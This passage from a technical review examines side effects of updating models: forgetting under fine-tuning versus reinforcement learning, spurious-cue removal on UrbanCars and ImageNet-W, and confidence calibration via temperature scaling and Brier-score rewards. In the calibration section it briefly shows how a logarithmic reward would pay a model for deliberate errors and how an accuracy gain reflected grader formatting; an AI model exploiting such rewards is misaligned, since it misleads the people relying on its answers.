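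To test this idea directly, the researchers calculated which fully accurate set of answers to the digit task was closest to the old network's outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the old model because it can only reward answers the model already produces, but supervised fine-tuning can also protect old abilities if its training answers are close to the old model's outputs.

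*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the difference between the two training methods with other models and tasks. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the task the models were taught and on the other tests.

| Model and task | Supervised: new task | Supervised: other tests | Reinforcement: new task | Reinforcement: other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
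| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

Both groups conclude that it helps to train a model on answers it has just produced, known as on-policy data. They disagree about how the KL divergence relates to forgetting. Chen and colleagues write that the link "does not always hold in our setting".

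One experiment by Chen and colleagues is hard to explain with the divergence account. They had the original model answer the training questions, then used only the right answers for supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's answers this way gives the always-correct set of outputs closest to the model's own. (Their proof uses the KL divergence with the old and new models swapped, which predicted forgetting in the digit network almost as well.) A model that learned exactly those outputs should therefore forget very little, but Chen and colleagues found severe forgetting. When they had the model produce fresh answers before each pass through the questions, it forgot little or nothing.

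The two findings may still be compatible. Repeated training on a fixed set of answers can push a model well past the outputs it is supposed to copy, just as too large a correction pushed case B past zero. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, though the model then learned less of the new task. If the models that forgot the most also ended up far from the original, the divergence would still have predicted their forgetting.

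They also found that removing a common part of reinforcement learning, a penalty for moving away from the original model, made little difference in most of their tests. This is consistent with the divergence account, because Shenfeld and colleagues also trained without the penalty and claim that reinforcement learning stays close to the original model anyway. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a larger divergence on a new task should damage old abilities, or whether the link holds for the largest models.

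Unlike either of those groups, Sheng and Lu tried to predict which individual answers a real update would break, using five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They checked whether adding the KL divergence, or a similar comparison of the two versions, improved forecasts based on the new model's confidence. On hard mathematics it did for three of the five updates, and on programming it helped more often than any other measure. On easier mathematics the gains were small and inconsistent. The programming results are uncertain because one of the two tests had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update.

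Sheng and Lu also checked whether the lost answers had been borderline, like the one about duplicate questions. They paired lost answers at random with answers that stayed right. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the old model had been less confident in the lost answer in 74% to 84% of pairs, depending on the update. On one programming test, the figure was 44% to 64%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A program can fail because of a single line, even if the model was confident about nearly every token in it.

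### When a better part makes the whole system worse

Many products combine several models, with one using another's output. Correcting one model can then cause errors elsewhere, even if the correction has no side effects within that model. Suppose a car's depth model reads every distance 10% too short, and the braking software has learned to compensate. If the developer fixes only the depth model, the braking software will calculate that an obstacle 100 metres away is 111 metres away. Retraining the braking software would solve this.

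In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) looked for cases that retraining doesn't solve, which they call self-defeating improvements. They studied a system that estimates depth from a pair of cameras and uses these estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. The depth model works out how far each point shifts between the two images, since nearby points shift more than distant ones. The researchers trained a new version that reduced the average error in these shifts from 1.28 to 1.21, then retrained the detectors on its output.

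The car detectors still got worse. One's score fell from 39.9 to 38.8 out of 100, and another's from 33.6 to 32.8. This was probably because the old depth model had been trained to minimise errors in distance, which made it concentrate on far-away points, while the new one concentrated on nearby points. Most cars in the test were fairly far away, where the new model was less accurate despite being better by its own measure. With perfect depth information, the first detector would have scored 68.1, so better depth estimates can help.

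One pedestrian detector's score fell much further, from 34.4 to 27.6. This was more surprising, because the test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depth model was more accurate. But the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier, and this seems to have made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues trained the detector on nearby pedestrians only, the new depth model raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2.

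A system can also get worse because two of its models start making the same mistakes. Suppose one model falsely reports a pedestrian in 20% of scenes and another does so in a different 10%, and neither ever misses a real one. A system that brakes only when both report a pedestrian is always right. Now the developer replaces the first model with a better one, which is wrong in only 10% of scenes, but the same 10% as the second model. The system will now brake unnecessarily in those scenes. Retraining the part that combines the two reports can't fix this, because it receives the same reports in those scenes as when a pedestrian is really there.

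## Why can removing one false cue make other cases worse?

When a model relies on a false cue, developers can train it to ignore that cue, for instance by varying the cue at random in the training data. This usually fixes cases in which the cue was misleading. But most data contain several false cues, and the model can then be misled by another one in cases it used to get right. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic evidence of this problem, which it named after the arcade game in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

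### Cars, backgrounds and objects

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a collection of artificial photographs. Each shows a car in the centre, a city or country background, and a second object to the right of the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. A network has to decide whether the car is an "urban" type, such as a hatchback, or a "country" type, such as a truck.

In the training images, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time. So does the object, independently of the background.

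| Background | Object | Share of training images |
|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 90.25% |
| misleads | matches | 4.75% |
| matches | misleads | 4.75% |
| misleads | misleads | 0.25% |

The test images contain all the combinations equally often. The researchers first calculated the accuracy a network would have if the combinations were as common as in training. They then measured how far its accuracy fell below that figure when only the background was misleading, when only the object was, and when both were. Worst-group accuracy alone would usually reflect only the case where both were misleading.

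A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way was 97.6% accurate on the training mix. The table shows its three gaps, in percentage points, alongside those of networks trained with various remedies.

| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
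| Group DRO, both sets of labels | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| EIIL, groups guessed after one pass | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, groups guessed after two passes | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Group DRO needs a label for the false cue in every training image, and gives more weight to the groups where the network does badly. With labels for the background only, it narrowed the background gap but more than doubled the object gap. With labels for the object only, the reverse happened. With labels for both, it narrowed all three gaps, but accuracy on the training mix fell to 91.6%.

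EIIL guesses the groups from the answers of a partly trained network instead of using labels. Li and colleagues found that the cues reflected in these answers change during training. After one pass through the training data, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of balanced test cases and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. This may explain why EIIL narrowed the background gap when it guessed the groups early in training and the object gap when it guessed them later.

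CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, doesn't target any particular cue. It narrowed the object gap but made the other two much wider.

### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a false cue in ImageNet. Many of its training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. None of the carton photographs in the usual test set have one. To find out whether networks use this cue, the researchers put a similar, semi-transparent watermark on every test photograph and called the result ImageNet-W.

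The watermark lowered accuracy by an average of 10.7 points across the models tested. A ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and one of its new errors was classifying a goldfish as a carton. Its accuracy on real cartons rose from 48% to 88%. Versions of CLIP, a model trained on at least hundreds of millions of web images, lost only four or five points, but they too recognised cartons more often when the watermark was present.

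The researchers then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images in which they had altered one cue. The table shows how many points of accuracy the network lost when they changed each cue in the test images, and how many points the watermark added to its accuracy on cartons.

| Cue altered in training | Loss from watermark | Gain on cartons from watermark | Loss from changed texture | Loss from changed background |
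|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Texture | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| Watermark | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| All three, Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training against texture or background made the network rely more on the watermark, because the edits left it visible or even made it stand out. The evidence for this is weak. The gain on cartons rose from 30 to 36 points, but the ImageNet test set has only 50 photographs per class, so the six-point increase represents three photographs. The loss across all classes hardly changed. The UrbanCars results, where some gaps doubled or tripled, are much stronger evidence that fixing one cue can make other cases worse.

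### A separate last layer for each cue

When a model trains on edits of every false cue at once, the edits can interfere with each other. For example, a change of texture can make a watermark more prominent. Li and colleagues therefore propose the Last Layer Ensemble, which gives a single network several last layers. One trains on unedited images, and each of the others trains on images with one kind of edit. A further layer learns to recognise which kind of edit an image has had, and its output determines how much each last layer contributes to the answer. When the researchers averaged the last layers instead, the watermark lowered accuracy by 17.8 points, compared with 6.2 for the full method.

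The method needs no labels for individual images, but developers must know in advance which kinds of false cue to edit. They would not have included the carton watermark before someone noticed it. The training edits also closely resembled the changes in the tests, since both swapped backgrounds or added watermarks. The good results therefore apply when the list of cues is complete and the edits are accurate.

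### How a right answer loses its support

The three-cue classifier described earlier shows why an incomplete list can cause new errors. It adds up log-odds, with a weight of 1 for the true cue, 1.5 for false cue A and 3 for false cue B. Suppose the developer varies B at random in all the training data. B then carries no information about the class, so its weight drops to zero. Because the cues are independent within each class, the other two weights stay the same.

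The table covers cases in which the true cue is right.

| Cue A | Cue B | Log-odds of the right class before | After removing B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 5.5 | 2.5 | still right |
| right | misleads | −0.5 | 2.5 | positive flip |
| misleads | right | 2.5 | −0.5 | negative flip |
| misleads | misleads | −3.5 | −0.5 | still wrong |

In the third row, the classifier was right only because B, a false cue, outweighed A. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) calls this accidental support. When B is removed, the classifier goes from 92% confident and right to 62% confident and wrong.

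After the developer removes B, the classifier's answer follows A instead on cases like the training data. Of its answers, 17.4% change from right to wrong and 3.9% change from wrong to right, so accuracy falls from 95% to 82%. In a new place where neither A nor B is related to the class, removing B leaves accuracy at 50% but lowers average confidence from 88% to 77%. If the developer also removes A, the classifier is 73% accurate in both places, and its average confidence is also 73%.

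### When a group of cases breaks

Alavi extends this reasoning to any number of false cues. Take a group of cases in which the true cue is right and the same false cues mislead. Let $M$ be the weight of the true cue, plus the weights of the false cues that point the right way, minus the weights of those that mislead. Cues already removed count as zero. The model gets the group right if $M$ is positive.

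Removing a false cue $j$ that points the right way lowers $M$ by its weight $w_j$. The group therefore goes from right to wrong exactly when

$$0 < M \le w_j$$

In the cases where only A misleads, $M$ is 2.5 and B has a weight of 3, so removing B makes the model get these cases wrong. If the true cue had a weight of 2 instead of 1, $M$ would be 3.5 and the model would still get them right without B.

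The worst group is the one in which all the remaining false cues mislead. Its total is the weight of the true cue minus the weights of those false cues, so removing any false cue raises the total. In the example, the total rises from −3.5 to −0.5 when the developer removes B, and to 1 when the developer also removes A. Worst-group accuracy therefore never falls as developers remove more false cues, although it may not rise at first. In the example, it stays at zero until the developer has removed both.

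Developers don't always have to remove every false cue. The model gets every group of cases right once the true cue outweighs the remaining false cues combined, and developers can reach that point fastest by removing the strongest false cues first.

This fits the Group DRO results on UrbanCars. When the network was trained with only background labels, it did worse on images where only the object was misleading, but better on images where both the object and the background were. The group that got worse makes up 4.75% of the training images, and the group that improved makes up 0.25%. If the images in use have a similar mix, a fix can raise worst-group accuracy and still cause more errors overall.

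### Does the model rely more on the remaining cue?

A wider gap doesn't prove that a model relies more on the other cue, though Li and colleagues interpret it that way. In the worked example, the weight of A is 1.5 both before and after the developer removes B. Accuracy in cases where only A misleads still falls from 100% to zero, because B no longer compensates. A better test is to change only A and see how much the score moves. In the example, it moves by 3 with or without B.

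Alavi also analyses noise-free training data, on which a model's weights can keep growing without limit and only their relative sizes settle. When a developer removes one cue, the remaining cues make up a larger share of the total weight, but the true cue's weight grows by the same factor as the false ones, and this shared growth doesn't change any answers. In one example with three false cues, removing the strongest raised each remaining weight by about 17%.

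In some real networks, however, reliance on another cue may actually grow. With CutMix, accuracy in cases where both UrbanCars cues were misleading fell from about 28% to 10%. Under the theory, removing a cue cannot by itself cause this drop, so CutMix probably made the network depend more on the background.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, found signs that one cue can reduce a network's reliance on another. They trained networks on photographs with backgrounds, watermarks, or both, then tested them on images with random backgrounds and watermarks. Networks trained with only backgrounds did worst, those trained with only watermarks did best, and those trained with both were in between. Zhao and colleagues infer that the watermark had reduced reliance on the background, so removing a weak cue could make a model rely more on a stronger one. In Alavi's logistic model, by contrast,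 adding an independent cue wouldn't change the weight of another. The comparison between networks relies on accuracy, though, so it has the same weakness as the UrbanCars gaps as a measure of reliance.

### Tests on simulated data and photographs

Alavi first tested the theory on simulated data with three false cues. The theory correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise, fall or stay the same in 99.4% of 19,200 combinations of group and removed cue. Accuracy fell in 98.4% of the 813 cases where the theory predicted a fall. Since the data followed the theory's assumptions, this mostly confirms that the derivation is right.

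The effect was much weaker when only half the training inputs had been edited, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. The worked example shows why. If the developer varies B in half the data, B is still right about 73% of the time, so its weight falls to about 1 instead of zero. The total is then 0.5 when only A misleads, and the answer stays right. But when both mislead, the total is −1.5, which is further from being fixed than the −0.5 that full editing would produce.

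Another test used photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial cues: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint pattern of stripes. Each cue matched the animal 95% of the time. An ordinary network got 99.2% of normal test cases right, but none of the cases where all four cues pointed to the wrong animal. After training with all four cues varied at random, it got 70.9% of those misleading cases right, but its accuracy on normal cases fell to about 73%.

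Alavi tried every combination of removed cues. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points in groups where the newly removed cue had pointed to the right answer and another cue still pointed to the wrong one. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% were in the predicted direction. Removing a further cue was predicted not to affect groups whose misleading cues were already gone, but their accuracy fell by 8.5 points. The networks couldn't always recognise the animal itself, and the remaining false cue had helped them classify some of those photographs correctly.

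Another experiment used eight artificial cues and removed four. In groups where only the other four could mislead the networks, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Learning to ignore some false cues did not help the networks ignore others.

The effect was smaller with real photographs of land birds and water birds. The false cues were the background, which matched the bird 95% of the time, and a watermark, which matched it 90% of the time. Removing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% in cases where only the watermark was misleading. Removing the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background was misleading. But worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% without the background, to 85.8% without the watermark, and to 98.2% without either. These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so they probably recognised the birds well enough to rely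 less on the false cues.

Alavi also rebuilt UrbanCars and tested Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to images that an early version of the network misclassifies. The method narrowed the background gap from 8.3 to 1.2 points but widened the object gap from 10.1 to 16.4. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 20% to 71%. Varying both cues directly raised it to 94% and left no gap larger than about two points.

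### Edits that damage the true cue

All this assumes that the edits change only the false cue. If editing software replaces the background of a photograph and accidentally turns a land bird into a water bird, the label becomes wrong, and the network learns to rely less on the bird's appearance.

In the worked example, suppose A had a weight of 0.8 instead of 1.5. Removing B would then be enough, because the true cue's weight of 1 would exceed 0.8. The true cue is right 73% of the time. If 10% of the edits reverse it, it is right in only 68% of the edited data, and its weight falls to 0.78. Cases in which A misleads then go wrong again. In general, if the true cue is right with probability $p$ and the remaining false cues have a total weight of $R$, the share of damaging edits must stay below

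$$\frac{p - 1/(1 + e^{-R})}{2p - 1}$$

Here the limit is about 9%. If the developer also removed A, $R$ would be zero and the limit would rise to 50%.

In the bird photographs, a few such edits undid the benefit. When Alavi varied the background and deliberately put the wrong kind of bird into 5% of the edited images, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, below the 66.5% of a network with no remedy. When the edits varied both the background and the watermark, accuracy was still 85.9% with the wrong bird in 10% of the images. The theory had predicted that a network with only the background cue removed would tolerate up to 10% wrong birds. Alavi lowered that limit to 3% after seeing the results, to account for one kind of bird being much rarer. The better fit is therefore weaker evidence than a correct prediction made beforehand would have been.

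Current image-editing software sometimes alters the object it should preserve and sometimes fails to change the background. One image generator altered the bird or car in 39% to 81% of the edits that a checking model accepted. Protecting the object almost eliminated this problem, but then only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background. On UrbanCars, accuracy for the worst-performing group reached 72% with automatic edits, compared with 94% with exact ones.

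### Penalties that can't tell the cues apart

Some remedies penalise large weights instead of editing any cue, in the hope that false cues will lose influence. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) shows that this can suppress the true cue too. The L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, favours models that use few inputs. If a true and a false cue always agree in training, the penalised model may keep the false one and drop the true one.

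Hong and colleagues also claim that the L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, always reduces the influence of a false cue. Their argument holds for certain combinations of inputs but not for each input separately. Suppose the true cue alone determines a numerical outcome, a false cue has a correlation of 0.9 with the true cue, and both cues have a variance of 1. With plenty of data and no penalty, the fitted weights are 1 for the true cue and 0 for the false one. An L2 penalty of strength 0.1 changes them to 0.725 and 0.225, so the model uses a cue it would otherwise ignore. Weight decay, which improved the calibration of image classifiers in experiments by Guo and colleagues, is a penalty of this kind.

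### Where the linear model may not apply

The partial-coverage theory assumes that the cues are independent within each class, but real cues often aren't. The side markers, scanner types and shoulder positions in the chest X-rays described earlier all depended on where the X-rays came from, so they tended to occur together. Suppose two false cues always agree in training and each has a weight of 1.5. If the developer varies one at random, training can give the other their combined weight of 3. The model's reliance on that cue then doubles, and worst-group accuracy could fall.

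The theory also takes the model's inputs as given, whereas a deep network has to learn what to detect. When Alavi retrained only the last layer of the cat-and-dog network, worst-group accuracy was 19%, compared with 71% after full retraining. The network had never learned to represent the animals well, so changing the last layer's weights couldn't make it use the true cue. The bird networks, which had trained on ImageNet first, reached 95.7% when only the last layer was retrained.

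It is less clear how well the approach works for language. Alavi trained BERT, a small language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using automatically rewritten examples. On a test designed to expose rules of thumb about sentence structure, the model scored 59.0% after ordinary training, 64.7% after training on all 12 kinds of rewrite, and 62.4% when rewrites were selected by their effect on the model. The rewriting software hardly ever produced pairs with the same words in which one sentence didn't follow from the other, so the training did little to address one of the main false cues.

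## What does it cost to make a model less overconfident?

Temperature scaling is the cheapest remedy for overconfidence, because it corrects a model's confidence and leaves its answers alone. It divides every logit by the same number $T$, called the temperature, before softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The developer first trains the network as usual and freezes its parameters, then runs it on labelled cases kept out of training, tries different temperatures and keeps the one with the lowest average loss, $-\ln p$. Suppose a two-class network gives its answer a logit of 4 and the other class a logit of 0 in every held-out case, and is right in 80% of them. Its confidence is 98%, but the loss is lowest when its confidence matches its 80% accuracy, which takes a temperature of about 2.9. The developer uses held-out cases because the network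 makes too few errors on its training examples for the loss to penalise logits that are too large.

A temperature of 2 would turn the logits of 4 and 0 into 2 and 0, lowering the confidence from 98% to 88%. The larger logit stays larger at any temperature, so the answer never changes and temperature scaling causes no negative flips.

Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of their 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013, and finding the temperature took a fraction of a second. More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling, which recombines the logits of all 100 classes with about 10,000 adjustable weights, raised the same network's ECE to 0.255 because it overfitted the 5,000 held-out photographs. Methods that assign a new confidence to each range of old confidence usually improved calibration but tended to change some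 answers, which lowered accuracy.

### Right answers that no longer pass

Lowering a model's confidence can change how a system uses an answer, even if the answer stays the same. Suppose a system acts on an answer only if the model's confidence is above 90%. With two classes and logits of 4 and 0, the confidence is 98%, so the system acts on the answer. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence to 88%, so the system withholds the answer even if it is right. The logit gap needed to exceed the threshold rises from 2.2 to 4.4, so the system now withholds answers with gaps between those values.

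Whether this is a loss depends on why the developer chose 90%. Suppose 100 answers have logits of 4 and 0, and 88 of them are right. A threshold of 90% makes sense if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. Acting on all 100 would then score 88 − 9 × 12 = −20, so it is better to withhold them, and the old confidence of 98% wrongly put them above the threshold. But if the developer chose 90% only because it worked well with the old confidence figures, lowering it to 75% restores the old decisions exactly. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change which of two cases has the higher confidence, so a new threshold may not reproduce the old decisions exactly.

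### One temperature for every case

Using a single temperature can also make confidence less accurate for cases where it was already accurate. This can happen when two equally large groups of cases all have logits of 4 and 0, but the network is right more often in one group than in the other.

| | Accuracy | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 98% | 98% | 88% |
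| Group 2 | 78% | 98% | 88% |

The correction lowers the overall ECE from 0.10 to zero. But group 1, which was perfectly calibrated, is now underconfident by 10 percentage points, and group 2 is still overconfident by 10. A system that withholds answers below 90% confidence would withhold every answer in group 1, although 98% of them are right. Calibrating both groups requires a temperature of 1 for group 1 and about 3.2 for group 2. The developer can apply separate temperatures only if the system can identify which group a case belongs to.

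Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out cases come from the same source as the cases the model is later used on. If blurred photographs lowered the accuracy to 60% but left the logits at 4 and 0, the corrected confidence would still be 88%. Ovadia and colleagues found this weakness in the tests on distorted photographs described earlier. Correcting for the new conditions requires labelled cases from those conditions.

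### Rewards that make honesty pay

Temperature scaling works on logits, so it can't directly correct the confidence a language model states in words. Developers can instead retrain the model with a reward that depends on its stated confidence. Damani and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtract the squared difference between the stated confidence $q$ and the result. A right answer therefore earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

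$$2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

This is highest when $q = p$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% scores 0.49 on average, while stating 100% scores 0.40 and stating 50% scores 0.45. When $q = p$, the average score is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Other proper scoring rules don't always have this second property. The logarithmic score would add $\ln q$ to the reward for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ to the reward for a wrong one. A model that gave an answer it knew to be wrong, with 0% confidence, would get a reward of zero. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would therefore get a higher reward for a deliberate error whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani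 and colleagues prove that a scoring rule with a limited penalty, such as the Brier score, avoids rewarding deliberate errors this way if the reward for being right is large enough.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and they had removed some of those paragraphs. The last two columns of the table are averages over six other tests.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
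|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that rates the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier reward lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on the training task and raised it by 2.3 points on the others. These are net changes, and two separately trained models will disagree on many individual answers whatever rewards they were trained with. The second model in the third row can't change any answers, but the developer has to train and run two large models.

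In a version trained on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples to teach the model to analyse its uncertainty. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly. They suspect the fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting, so the drop probably came from that step rather than from the reward.

Some published rewards are not proper scoring rules. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes one that penalises the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Without the smoothing, the penalty would encourage overconfidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the average penalty at confidence $q$ would be $0.7(1-q) + 0.3q = 0.7 - 0.4q$, which is lowest at 100% confidence. Smoothing helps if it brings the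 measure of accuracy closer to 70%.

### Stating doubt at the end or along the way

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested the same Brier reward on factual questions. They report that accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Always stating 35.8% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the new confidence figures help tell right answers from wrong ones. The share of errors made with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%, although the paper describes two ways of sorting the errors and doesn't make clear how they relate. Right answers also received lower confidence, so a system with a fixed confidence threshold would withhold some of them, as with temperature scaling.

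They also trained a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable, so that another program could look up the missing facts before the model settled on an answer. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned nothing with it. Using the marker therefore pays when

$$3.5p > 5p - 2(1 - p)$$

which means when the chance of being right is below about 57%.

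Average accuracy over six sets of questions rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the model probably didn't gain knowledge. The grading program read only the final line of each reply, and the share of replies with a proper final line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. Among replies that had one, accuracy was about 30% before and 29% after.

The marker exposed more errors. Together with a probe of the model's activations, it triggered a search for more information on 576 of 653 wrong answers, compared with 128 of 848 before training. About 83% of the answers that triggered a search were wrong, so roughly 116 right answers also triggered one. This adds searches, but a right answer becomes wrong only if the search misleads the model.

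### Teaching a model to use the whole scale

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence figures that a model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models stated less than 50% confidence in under 5% of their replies. After training with the Brier reward, one of them was 39 points less accurate on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

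Their explanation is that training strengthens a figure in proportion to how often the model already uses it. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states figure $i$, $u_i$ the average reward for that figure and $J$ the average reward overall, the push on the figure's logit is

$$\pi_i (u_i - J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 99 out of 100 attempts and 50% in the other. Training then pushes the model towards 50% about 25 times more weakly than if it stated each figure half the time.

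Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage of supervised fine-tuning, called CalibSFT, before the reinforcement learning. They have the model answer each question 50 times, then replace the confidence stated in each answer with a target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and that answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. The training set contains the same number of examples for each target. The model learns the confidence figures from every example but the reasoning only from the right answers, so it doesn't learn to imitate its own errors.

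They tested Qwen3-8B on eight sets of mathematical questions and eight of other kinds.

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.255 |
| Brier reward only | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then Brier reward | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |

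Starting with CalibSFT raised accuracy by an average of 1.2 points in mathematics and 1.5 points elsewhere across five reinforcement learning methods. One of the five, DCPO, appears to be the method with the absolute-difference reward. Without CalibSFT, it had a lower ECE in mathematics (0.122) than the Brier reward did, so a proper scoring rule like the Brier reward doesn't guarantee the best calibration in practice.

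Some losses also don't show up in the averages. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the original model was 94% accurate with an ECE of only 0.034. CalibSFT alone raised the ECE to 0.306. Because accuracy was about 95%, overconfidence can explain hardly any of that error, so the model had become far too underconfident on problems it could solve. The same thing happened to group 1 in the temperature example. Further training with the Brier reward lowered the ECE to 0.028.

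The loss on DROP, a reading test with some arithmetic, was more lasting. With two of the five methods, models that had started with CalibSFT ended up 3 and 5 points less accurate than those that hadn't. For DCPO, ECE also rose from 0.023 to 0.136, although its confidence scores ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably. The preparation also takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues generated 1.8 million answers to obtain 34,900 training examples.

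### When learning to decline loses right answers

A model can also avoid confident errors by abstaining, but learning to decline some questions may lead it to decline others that it used to answer correctly. Zhang (2026) counted these losses in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, using a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and multiple-choice questions about images. Some questions had no correct option, and others had unsuitable options or the wrong image. The model could decline by choosing "none of the above".

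Zhang first fine-tuned the model on 677 answerable examples. On the test, the model gained 57 right answers and lost 29, and it became slightly worse at declining to answer. All the methods for teaching it to decline started from this version.

Zhang's own method, ReFrain, leaves the model unchanged. A linear probe reads the logits for the first token of the answer and scores how answerable the question seems. If the score is below a threshold, the system replaces the model's answer with "none of the above", and otherwise it keeps the answer. To set the threshold, Zhang runs the model on separate calibration questions and allows only a certain share of them to go from right to wrong:

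$$\tau = \text{the highest threshold with } \frac{\text{right answers scoring below the threshold}}{\text{all answerable questions}} \le \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, the threshold can't exceed the lowest score among the right answers. With $\varepsilon = 0.5\%$, the 2,406 answerable calibration questions allow up to 12 losses, and the chosen threshold caused 11.

The two thresholds were −10.2 and −6.2. Read as log-odds, they mean that the system declines only if the probe's estimated chance that the question is answerable is below 0.004% or 0.2%, respectively, compared with a default of 50%. The probe itself seems overconfident, since with a calibrated probe, only about nine questions would have been answerable even if all 4,567 calibration questions had scored below 0.2%.

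The test had 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones, counting each reordering of the options separately. CLIP-UP EmbLoRA, one of the methods Zhang compared, retrains the model with an added signal of how well the image and text match.

| Method | Unanswerable questions declined | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | New right answers kept, out of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
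| Starting model | 54.6% | – | – | 57 |
| ReFrain, $\varepsilon = 0$ | 61.9% | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| ReFrain, $\varepsilon = 0.5\%$ | 74.1% | 8 | 0 | 55 |
| Same probe, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 | 45 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 64.7% | 62 | 41 | 40 |
| Ordinary abstention training | 87.5% | 140 | 33 | 23 |

EmbLoRA's accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 0.4 points, because its 41 corrections offset most of the 62 correct answers it lost. After ordinary abstention training, the model lost 60% of the answers it had just learned but only 2% of those it had got right all along. The 57 newly learned answers were probably harder and less secure, and they came from only 28 groups of related images, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

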